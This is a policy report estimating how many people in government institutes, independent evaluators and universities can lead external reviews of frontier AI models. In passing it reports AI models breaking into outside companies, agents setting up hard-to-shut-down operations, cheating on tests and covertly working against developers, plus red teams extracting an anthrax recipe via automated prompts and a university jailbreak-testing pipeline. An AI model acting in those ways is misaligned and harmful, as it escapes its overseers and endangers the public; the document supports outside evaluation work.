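The main drawback is that new models appear between reviews. METR's report came out nine weeks after its assessment window closed. In that time OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta released Muse Spark. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on the day of the report. The companies had given METR their most capable internal models, so its findings may not have been as out of date as they seem. Still, METR expected AI agents to become substantially better within months at setting up unauthorised operations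 that are hard to shut down.

At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would each release six or seven better models between yearly reviews. Outsiders would lose the chance to find a dangerous ability while the developer could still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. This matters most for biological and cyber risks, where a single new model can make an attack easier, and for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back. A company that knows the review dates could also launch a risky model just after a review.

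One compromise is to add a short outside test for each release that clearly beats the developer's previous best. The Code already requires developers to run similar, lighter tests at set points in a model's life, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing, but they can do so without outsiders. If outside reviewers ran these tests, demand for reviewers would again depend on the number of releases, but each test would take far less time than a full review.

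### Models that only the company uses

Release counts also leave out models that a developer runs internally, which can do harm before any customer uses them. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was still in testing. Freedman and Hadfield also describe how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. Anthropic found out months later, when it checked its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent either incident.

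Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, concludes that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reports. He and some other evaluators want outside testing during training. The argument is strong for risks that come from the model's own behaviour, but weaker for misuse by the public, because a terrorist needs access to a model to get its help. For that risk, the release date (or the theft of the model) still matters most.

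The laws only partly cover internal models. The Code requires developers to keep assessing risk throughout a model's life, but they must bring in outside evaluators mainly when a model is released to the market or later changed, so a model kept inside the company could avoid outside evaluation. Illinois goes further, since a framework under SB 315 must address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that developers must regularly send the state summaries of how they assessed those risks. The yearly audit should therefore cover some of a company's internal practices, even if the auditor never tests an unreleased model.

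Companies do not publish how many such models they have, so the table below assumes two a year for each developer.

| What sets off a review | Basis | Calculation | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model takes the overall lead on Epoch's index | Count | — | 7 |
| A developer beats its own previous best | Count | — | at least 18 |
| The same releases, with a separate review for each of the Code's four risks | Arithmetic | 18 × 4 | 72 |
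| Illinois audit, if all five developers qualify | Arithmetic | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| Company-level review every six months | Assumed schedule | 5 × 2 | 10 |
| Internal models, reviewed one at a time for four risks | Assumed number of models | 5 × 2 × 4 | 40 |

The total of 72 reviews a year would be lower if developers used the Code's exemptions or if one team covered two risks. If the Code applied to 15 developers, the top of the chairs' range, and each matched the five companies' average of 3.6 releases a year, they would release 54 models a year and need 216 reviews.

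Adding up the rows could count some work twice, because some of the reviews could be combined. The 40 reviews of internal models would be unnecessary if company-level reviewers examined those models during their visits, as METR did in its pilot. An Illinois audit could also be part of one of the ten company-level reviews if the auditor has the technical skill for both.

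## Reviewers in government institutes

The best-documented groups of government reviewers are at two national institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, and the US centre at NIST has perhaps 20 to 30 employees, including non-technical staff. Neither publishes how many of its people could lead a review of a frontier model. A reasonable estimate is that 15 to 45 people across the two could.

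### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government announced the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023. The institute reportedly had about 30 technical staff in its first year. If that unverified figure is right, the number had more than tripled by June 2026, when the institute put it at "100+". In November the institute still gave the number as over 100, though it described itself as growing quickly, so it is unclear how far past 100 it has grown.

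The institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams, but does not give their size. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, puts the whole institute at roughly 100 employees. That conflicts with the institute's count of its technical staff unless the other teams are very small. The newspaper may have used the technical count for the whole staff.

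Nor does the institute publish how its technical staff divide between testing models and other research. Its list of example research areas gives some idea:

- Four areas are mainly about what models can do or what users can make them do: cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomy and human influence.
- Alignment and control combine tests with work on remedies, such as ways to oversee a model that does not behave as intended.
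- Societal resilience is about how the rest of society copes with AI, so it probably involves little testing of new models.

Many staff probably do both kinds of work, because good tests depend on earlier research. In May 2026, New York Times reporters watched four of the institute's experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, the experts used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually gave them a full recipe. The attack was quick, but someone had to develop the algorithm first. The same red team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

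Some of the institute's work resembles a review but is not tied to a developer's release. One study found that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Another, published in *Science*, measured how AI models persuade people. The staff who do such studies could probably also test a new model, but not at the same time.

The institute's budget is £66 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, says the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. The New York Times gives a total of £360 million, probably because it counts a longer period.

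Most of this money goes to things other than reviewers. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, so even if 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual budget. The rest has to cover costs such as pensions, taxes, other staff, computing and research grants. The institute also has priority access to government computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

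In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its current annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement did not include a hiring target. The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab is not meant to test frontier models, and it may compete with the institute for biologists who understand AI.

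The institute's existing staff are also taking on more work. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluation. The institute will also publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

Advising ministers takes time, especially from senior staff. In November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September and took a second role as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

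### The US centre at NIST

The US centre was founded in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) notes that the change removed the word "safety". The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (NIST).

The centre was probably last renamed in October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By the next day, NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). In late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the centre as "recently renamed".

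#### Staff and money

NIST gives no headcount for the centre. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts it at 20 to 30 full-time employees, a figure taken from another publication. The institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, wants Congress to give the centre much more money, so it has a reason to stress how small the centre is. But the figure fits the centre's budget, and the Associated Press also calls the centre "tiny".

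According to the America First Policy Institute, most of the staff are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning experts, and some have worked at frontier AI companies. Others are national security experts who focus on technology. The think tank does not say how many staff are in each group.

The centre gets about $10 million a year. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), another Associated Press story, puts that at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The America First Policy Institute says the centre has received $30 million since 2024, which is consistent with $10 million a year for three years. It also says the centre has no regular annual appropriation. Without one, the centre may find it hard to promise anyone a long-term job.

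Several people and organisations want the centre to grow. The think tank recommends $50 million to $100 million a year. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

#### What else the staff have to do

Testing new American models is only part of the centre's job. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice from December 2025, mentions seventeen tasks that the centre received under the president's AI Action Plan. The centre has 20 to 30 employees, or between one and two per task. The tasks include evaluating Chinese models for political bias, writing guidance for other agencies, helping to set standards for secure data centres and coordinating a hackathon.

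The centre's duties also affect which frontier reviews its staff can do. Its evaluations are unclassified and focus on demonstrable risks, and the examples it gives are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It doesn't list loss of control, which is one of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. The centre has done relevant research on how AI agents cheat on tests, but its staff probably have less experience assessing loss of control than testing hacking ability.

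#### Departures and recruitment

The centre has had trouble keeping leaders. The government fired a new director within days of his appointment in April 2026, according to Head Topics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a copy of an Associated Press story. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

The centre has also lost other staff, but the Associated Press does not say how many or when they left. The estimate of 20 to 30 employees is therefore less certain, because it may include some of them. Five departures would be between a sixth and a quarter of a team that size.

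According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's reports on AI systems had stopped. Staff may still be testing models in private, but outsiders can no longer use published reports to judge how many reviews the centre completes. Officials there have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics who want the centre's findings to be independent.

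The December 2025 notice shows which skills the centre was short of or expected to need. It listed software engineers, AI researchers, cyber experts, biosecurity experts and computational and structural biologists, among others. People could join as federal employees or guest researchers, or work with the centre through a non-profit. NIST did not say how many posts were open. In a briefing three months later, NIST (2026) asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster.

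#### Help from other agencies and outside partners

The centre can also draw on specialists it does not employ. It leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which brings together experts from across the federal government to evaluate models. In March 2026 the other members were:

- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency;
- the Department of Energy;
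- the Department of War;
- the National Security Agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

TRAINS helps most with specialist knowledge, such as that of a nuclear scientist at the Department of Energy. The centre's own staff probably still do much of the engineering and elicitation work. NIST does not say how many people take part in TRAINS or how much of their time they give, so the headcount cannot include them.

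The centre also works with outside organisations, including METR, SecureBio, RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. These partnerships can give it access to private tests. For example, the data company Scale AI developed a set of 600 chemistry questions through its partnership with the centre and tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. The centre's staff don't have to write such a test themselves, but they still have to work out what the results imply about the risk.

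More than 290 organisations belong to a wider NIST consortium on AI, but they include Google and OpenAI, as well as state and local governments, so the total is not a count of independent reviewers. People who work for METR or SecureBio, which are partners of the centre, are already in the non-government pool, so counting them as government reviewers would count them twice.

### The European AI Office and other national institutes

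The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its staff need enough technical skill to tell whether the evidence in a developer's report on a model supports the report's conclusions, even when they do not test the model themselves.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can also evaluate models itself, for example when a developer's documents do not show whether it complies. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this on its behalf. They would help the office handle a sudden rise in work, but many would come from the same organisations that developers hire for their own reviews.

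According to the New York Times, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to the British one. South Korea also has one. The America First Policy Institute puts total funding at $39 million for Singapore's institute and $36 million for Canada's, both more than the US centre's total of $30 million. These totals are not annual budgets, and, as the British figures show, funding does not reliably indicate the number of reviewers.

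Some of these institutes may have capable staff who have had little chance to test the newest models before release. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the US with access to it, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Staff at other institutes outside the US could only have read about Mythos, so they missed the practical experience that staff in London gained.

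### The count so far

The table separates published figures from outside estimates. "Not counted" means only that no figure is included here; the body may well publish one.

| Institute | Technical staff | Other staff | Budget | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | over 100 (published) | no number given | £66 million a year | June and November 2026 | AI Security Institute |
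| US centre at NIST | most of 20 to 30 employees (outside estimate) | the rest of the 20 to 30 | about $10 million a year | 2026 | America First Policy Institute for staff, Associated Press for budget |
| Singapore | not counted | not counted | $39 million in total | 2024 | America First Policy Institute |
| Canada | not counted | not counted | $36 million in total | 2024 | America First Policy Institute |
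| European AI Office | not counted | not counted | not counted | — | — |
| Australia, China, France, India, Japan, South Korea | not counted | not counted | not counted | — | — |

The first two rows add up to at least 120 people, most of them technical. The UK accounts for most of that total, so the total's accuracy depends far more on the UK figure than on the American one.

### How many could lead a frontier review

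To lead a review, a person has to choose the tests, recognise when a model has not shown its full ability, and decide what the results mean for one kind of risk. The number of government staff who can do all this is smaller than the number of technical staff for several reasons:

- Some technical staff do research that involves little testing of new models.
- Others build shared tools, such as the British institute's open-source testing software, Inspect, and may lack the subject expertise to interpret a result.
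- Junior staff can run tests before they have the experience to design them.
- Some domain specialists lack elicitation skills.

The estimate below is illustrative, because only the British staff number comes from an institute and the shares are assumptions. The one-quarter share assumes one tester in a team of four can lead a review. The one-half share also counts people who could lead but currently work under someone else. Leading does not always require long experience, since the head of the British red team was 25 in May 2026.

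| Step | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 | 15 to 25 (assumed, from 20 to 30 employees) |
| Share who mainly test models (assumed) | one half to three quarters | one half to three quarters |
| Share of those who could lead (assumed) | one quarter to one half | one quarter to one half |
| People able to lead a review | 13 to 38 | 2 to 9 |

The two columns add up to between 15 and 47 people, so the working range for the UK and the US together is about 15 to 45. If the British institute really has 150 technical staff, the top of the range rises to about 65. The nine other bodies in the count would add 9 to 27 people if each had one to three able to lead a review, but the range excludes them because that estimate is a guess with no headcount behind it.

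Few of these people could lead every kind of review. If they were spread evenly across the four risks in the EU's Code, there would be about 4 to 11 for each. In practice, there are probably more people in cyber and biology than in loss of control, at least in the US.

Reviewing a whole company, rather than testing a single model, requires some knowledge of how developers train and use their models internally. Accounts differ on how much of this knowledge the British institute's staff have. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, while the New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

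The American part of the range is small enough for individual departures to matter. If nine people at the US centre can lead a review, losing one removes about a tenth of that capacity, and if only two can, it removes half.

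## Reviewers in independent evaluation organisations

METR, the best documented of the independent evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). The leading developers employ thousands of people. An estimated 13 to 43 people across METR and nine other organisations could lead a frontier review, and most of them specialise in loss of control.

### Ten organisations and their staff

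A dash in the table means only that the table gives no figure. The organisation may well publish one.

| Organisation | Main specialism | Funding | Latest staff figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | AI agents and loss of control | Donations, with about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 | 25 technical, 7 operations, plus leadership and policy staff |
| Apollo Research | Models that covertly work against their developers | — | 6 on its OpenAI assessment |
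| Redwood Research | Loss of control | $10 million in revenue in 2023, $22,060 in 2024 | — |
| Transluce | Quality of evaluations, including alignment tests | — | — |
| Goodfire | Inner workings of models | — | — |
| SecureBio | Biology | — | — |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | — | — |
| Vals AI | Benchmarks for industry tasks | $40 million funding round in August 2026 | about 30, up from 8 earlier in the year |
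| AVERI | Standards for audits | — | at least 5 in January 2026 |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Testing of models and safeguards | Anthropic pays for its evaluation work there | — |

In November 2026, METR named 25 technical staff and listed its leadership separately. The list of 25 probably omits some people who lead reviews, since it does not include Wijk, one of the three Hugging Face investigators.

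METR published ten reviews between March and early November 2026, counting the eight in its *Updates* plus the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation. Many were narrow in scope. For example, METR evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research but did not assess the model's alignment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

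METR has $71 million in commitments, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office on loss of control.

Redwood's finances look much less secure. In the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, itbb reports from tax filings that Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 while taking in almost nothing, and that its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The fall in revenue may look worse than it was, because charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. At an assumed $200,000 to $300,000 per employee per year, $2.9 million would have paid for roughly 10 to 15 people.

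Vals AI and AVERI matter less to the count of qualified reviewers than their work on evaluation suggests. Vals AI is a for-profit startup that benchmarks how well models do the work of particular industries. Its staff know how to build tests, but they may not be able to judge whether a model helps with making a bioweapon.

Fortune reported the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Five of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* listed AVERI as their affiliation. Another, Patricia Paskov, listed the University of Oxford but was AVERI's director of standards by September, according to NPR. So far AVERI has mostly worked on how audits should be done.

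### What developers' own documents show

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report that includes the results of safety tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and matches each one to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders.

Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer did the evaluation itself. About 166 came from others. The average card cites about seven evaluations, of which about two involve an outsider.

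Different developers cite the same outside evaluators, so adding up the evaluators each one cites would count many people several times. The study also found that some evaluators receive money from the developers they help evaluate.

Funding for the evaluations comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. It is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators had been matched at random. One funder leaving the field could therefore weaken several evaluators at once, even if they appear to be separate organisations.

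FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, is an example of a test that outsiders write and a developer pays for. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. It can see the questions and solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch held back. The mathematicians are skilled, but only those 50 questions give a result that OpenAI could not have prepared for.

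The mapping cannot show how many reviewers there are because it counts evaluations, and a short question set and several weeks of expert red teaming could each count as one. It also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Some of the deepest outside work, such as METR's three-week tests of monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, is not about a single release and may never appear in a system card. The 68% is a share of the tests developers cite, and outsiders' share of all review work could be higher or lower.

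The researchers conclude that the field needs more transparency, more funders and stronger bridging institutions.

### How independence rules shrink the pool

A person can be well qualified to review frontier models and still be a poor choice to review a particular company. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* later put the number of signatures at more than 200. The letter sets three minimum conditions, which AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes:

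- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

#### Payment

The third condition allows a developer to pay for a review as long as the fee doesn't depend on the reviewer's conclusions. METR is stricter. It takes no payment for its reviews and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. But it has disclosed that its free use of the companies' models and its access to non-public ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

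A fixed fee does not remove the pressure on an evaluator that hopes to be hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. If every evaluator had to follow METR's rule, however, only those with generous donors could do the work, and commercial firms would have to find someone other than the developer to pay them.

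Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a shared fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Top companies would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. The fund would let more firms qualify as independent, but it would not help with the other two kinds of conflict, outside business and personal ties.

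#### Other business with the developer

Accenture, a consulting firm, is the clearest case. Anthropic chose it as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The two companies had announced a joint business group nine months earlier, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture.

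Accenture seems to meet the first of the letter's conditions, and nothing public suggests that its fee depends on its findings. It does not seem to meet the second, because a harsh report on Claude could hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell.

Anthropic says it will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation because the work is important and urgent, but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until those exist, it plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. METR, for example, is discussing a pilot that it would fund with its own money.

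This is a reasonable answer on payment, since no pooled fund was ready, but it does not address the commercial partnership. When NPR asked about the potential conflict, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which do not mention it.

Having Accenture evaluate a different developer would not necessarily solve the problem. Accenture plans to do similar evaluation work for other AI companies, but it announced a commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Other large firms have similar ties. Deloitte is among Anthropic's *Service partners*, and the consulting firm Bain joined the top tier of Anthropic's partner network in August 2026.

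Goodfire may have a different kind of conflict at OpenAI, because a team that has helped to fix a model is badly placed to judge whether the fix worked. Its platform is meant to help debug unwanted behaviour, improve the models' alignment and monitor their training, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

#### Careers and personal ties

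Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work, in both directions. Suppose 30 people can lead reviews, and six of them left one developer in the past two years. A two-year cooling-off period would leave 24 people able to review that developer, though all 30 could still review the others. A cooling-off period for reviewers moving to AI companies could also discourage people from becoming reviewers, because they would have to wait before taking a job at one.

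Personal relationships between reviewers and AI company staff are harder to regulate. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and it has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against the potential for bias. If the field were larger, METR could replace anyone with a close tie, but it may have nobody else with the right skills.

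#### The developer's choice of reviewers

Developers also narrow the pool. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can approve or reject each member of the outside team in many of its new assessments. This could keep out someone who poses a security risk, or someone whose past findings embarrassed the company.

Evaluators and AI companies have also discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters. Such a rule would prevent the six Apollo staff who are to spend four months at OpenAI from doing embedded work elsewhere during that period, even if they had spare time.

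### Do audit and consulting firms add reviewers?

For now, large audit and consulting firms mainly supply process auditors, who check whether a company did what it said it would do. These auditors can handle the compliance side of the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, but only a technical reviewer can judge whether a developer's tests would have found a dangerous capability.

The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders can confirm technical evaluations that the developer has already done. An audit firm could check the records of such an evaluation, but would probably need help to tell whether the developer had drawn out everything the model could do.

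The firms' large numbers of AI-trained staff do not show how many people can review frontier models. Accenture's 30,000 people are learning to use Claude in clients' businesses. Bain has given Claude to its 19,000 employees, and the top tier of the partner network requires 1,000 certified practitioners, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). None of this involves learning to get past a model's safeguards or to notice when it is underperforming on purpose.

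Faculty is a partial exception. Its work at Anthropic will include red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). All of these require technical reviewers. But the strength that Anthropic mentions is Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI, which is more useful for finding failures in ordinary commercial use than for judging whether a model could help make a weapon.

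Faculty is unlikely to run short of money. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $400 million a year between them if spent evenly. At an illustrative $500,000 a year per reviewer, including computing and support, that would pay for 800 reviewers, many times the number of people who can lead a frontier review today. Faculty will have to train most of its reviewers or hire them from elsewhere, and hiring from METR or the UK AI Security Institute would not add to the total number of reviewers.

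Established evaluators have a smaller advantage over newcomers in embedded work than in testing. Hardly anyone has much experience with embedded work, because most outside evaluations so far have not given evaluators access to a developer's live internal systems (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

New firms may also have less freedom to publish at first. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators control what they publish if it has worked with them before, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones while they learn how its models operate. Even if a newcomer's staff are as skilled as METR's, the public has less reason to rely on a report that the developer had to approve.

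Process auditors can still give existing technical reviewers more time to work on models by taking over the record-checking in five Illinois audits a year.

### How many could lead a frontier review

METR is the only organisation in the estimate below with a published count of technical staff. The estimate assumes that one quarter to one half of these staff could lead a review, the same shares used for the government institutes' testers. It omits the earlier deduction for staff who mainly do other research, because METR's main work is assessing AI systems and developing ways to assess them. Ten published reviews in about eight months are consistent with this range but do not prove it. All the other numbers are assumptions.

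| Specialism | Organisations | Basis | People able to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | METR | One quarter to one half of 25 technical staff | 6 to 13 |
| Loss of control | Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Transluce, Goodfire | One to four each | 4 to 16 |
| Biology | SecureBio | One to four | 1 to 4 |
| Cyber | Irregular | One to four | 1 to 4 |
| Harmful manipulation | None of the ten | — | 0 |
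| Several risks | Faculty | One to four | 1 to 4 |
| Benchmarks and audit standards | Vals AI, AVERI | None or one each | 0 to 2 |
| **Total** | | | **13 to 43** |

The estimate counts each person once, at one employer, to avoid double-counting. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, could easily have been counted two or three times. He was the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation, CNBC described the third member of the team as a METR contractor, and by November METR listed him among its technical staff. The estimate also leaves out METR's advisors, research collaborators and specialist partners, since many of them probably have jobs elsewhere. METR's work for the European AI Office does not add anyone to the government total.

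Of the 13 to 43 people, 10 to 29 work on loss of control. The US centre at NIST probably has less experience with this risk, so independent evaluators partly fill a gap in government. They add little in the other fields. Only one to four biologists can lead a review, so two developers who release models in the same week may compete for the same person. None of the ten organisations specialises mainly in harmful manipulation, so developers who want an outside test of it may have to rely on the UK institute or on universities.

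The true total could be higher because the table covers only ten of the few dozen organisations in the field. It omits Palisade Research, for example, which studies what AI systems can do. If 20 other organisations had up to one qualified lead each, the top of the range would rise to 63, but this is a guess that isn't based on staff figures.

The letter's ban on other significant business would remove only Faculty from the table, lowering the range to between 12 and 39. This loss is small today, but it would grow as Accenture and Anthropic spend their $2 billion, because the reviewers they train would work for a firm that the letter's conditions exclude.

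## Academic research groups as reviewers

Universities have many people with relevant skills, but few academics have publicly reported testing a frontier model before its release. By a rough estimate, 180 to 900 academic researchers work in the relevant fields, and 9 to 45 of them could lead a frontier review today.

### What universities can contribute

Universities have biologists, chemists, security researchers and psychologists, and the independent evaluators are short of most of these specialists. Academics' expertise may matter most for harmful manipulation, because none of the ten evaluators in the previous section specialises in it and psychologists already run experiments on how people change their minds. Academics could also study effects that catastrophic-risk tests do not cover. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found major gaps in how developers and outsiders assess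 AI's effects on society.

Academics can also study whether evaluation methods are valid. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that an evaluator can apply a method correctly and still draw a conclusion the method doesn't support. They want "validation institutions", which could include academic labs, to study evaluation methods and share the materials so that others can repeat the work. Much of this work needs no access to unreleased models, and a validated test can be used in several reviews.

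### How large the pool is

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) writes that "thousands" of researchers at US universities are eager to stress-test AI systems. It uses the number to argue for legal protection, and researchers who are eager to test a model may not be able to find the limit of its abilities.

The estimate below starts from the number of projects funded by the Alignment Project, an international research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute says the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. Every row after the first is an assumption or follows from one.

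| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Projects in the first round (published) | 60 | 60 |
| University groups among them (assumed: half to all) | 30 | 60 |
| Other groups in evaluation, interpretability, red teaming or AI security (assumed: one or two for each funded group) | 30 | 120 |
| Total groups | 60 | 180 |
| Researchers, at three to five per group (assumed) | 180 | 900 |
| Able to lead a frontier review (assumed: one in twenty) | 9 | 45 |

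The one-in-twenty share is low because most of these researchers have never had to elicit a frontier model's full capabilities on a deadline. The total may also repeat people from the earlier counts, since some academics work for an evaluator or a national institute as well.

The number of academic groups that have reviewed an unreleased frontier model is even harder to estimate. The clearest public case is one joint team from two Spanish universities. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found about 166 evaluations by outsiders of all kinds in system cards, and the same evaluators recur across developers. Therefore, probably between a handful and a few dozen academic teams have this experience.

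### A university team that tested an unreleased model

The Spanish team tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, through the company's early-access programme. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, describe how five researchers from Mondragon University and the University of Seville used a tool they had already built. It works in three steps:

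1. A language model writes unsafe requests that combine 14 subjects (such as terrorism or self-harm), six writing styles and five persuasion techniques.
2. The tool sends the requests to the model under test.
3. Another language model judges whether each answer is safe.

The researchers ran 10,080 requests between 21 and 29 January 2025. They then read the 151 answers that the judging model had marked as unsafe or uncertain, and confirmed that 87 were unsafe. They did not read the other 9,929, so they would have missed any unsafe answer that the judging model passed.

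OpenAI's interface rejected 4,491 of the requests, about 45%, for violating its usage policy. The researchers think most of these never reached the model. Because they could not switch the filter off, they tested OpenAI's whole system rather than the model alone, and they did not know whether the filter would remain after release.

If all five researchers worked full time for the seven working days of the testing period, they spent 280 reviewer-hours, within the range for a standard review. This excludes the time they spent building the tool, without which they could hardly have tested so much in nine days. The test was also much narrower than a standard review of a weapons risk, because it measured whether the system refused harmful requests, not how much a determined expert could get out of the model.

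### Anthropic's pilot with Stanford and Oxford

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude. Two were academic (the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford), and the third was METR. Each group analysed its own sample of about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) had recommended that AI companies pilot larger data-sharing programmes with researchers.

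The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them about each conversation, and Anthropic's software grouped the answers into categories. The researchers received only descriptions of the categories and the number of conversations in each, not the conversations themselves.

This protected users' privacy but made mistakes hard to catch. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but it was not practical to repeat the privacy review each time an outside group changed a question. The outside groups practised on a public set of conversations instead, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's data.

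The agreements let the researchers publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, its confidential information and information that might help people misuse Claude. But it had the final say on which data to share. It redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the categories in each study, and dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

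The Stanford lab found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in over half of the conversations. This is useful evidence about how people rely on AI that a test before release could not have produced. But it provides little evidence of whether a new model can help make a weapon, so the pilot does not add to the number of groups that have reviewed an unreleased model.

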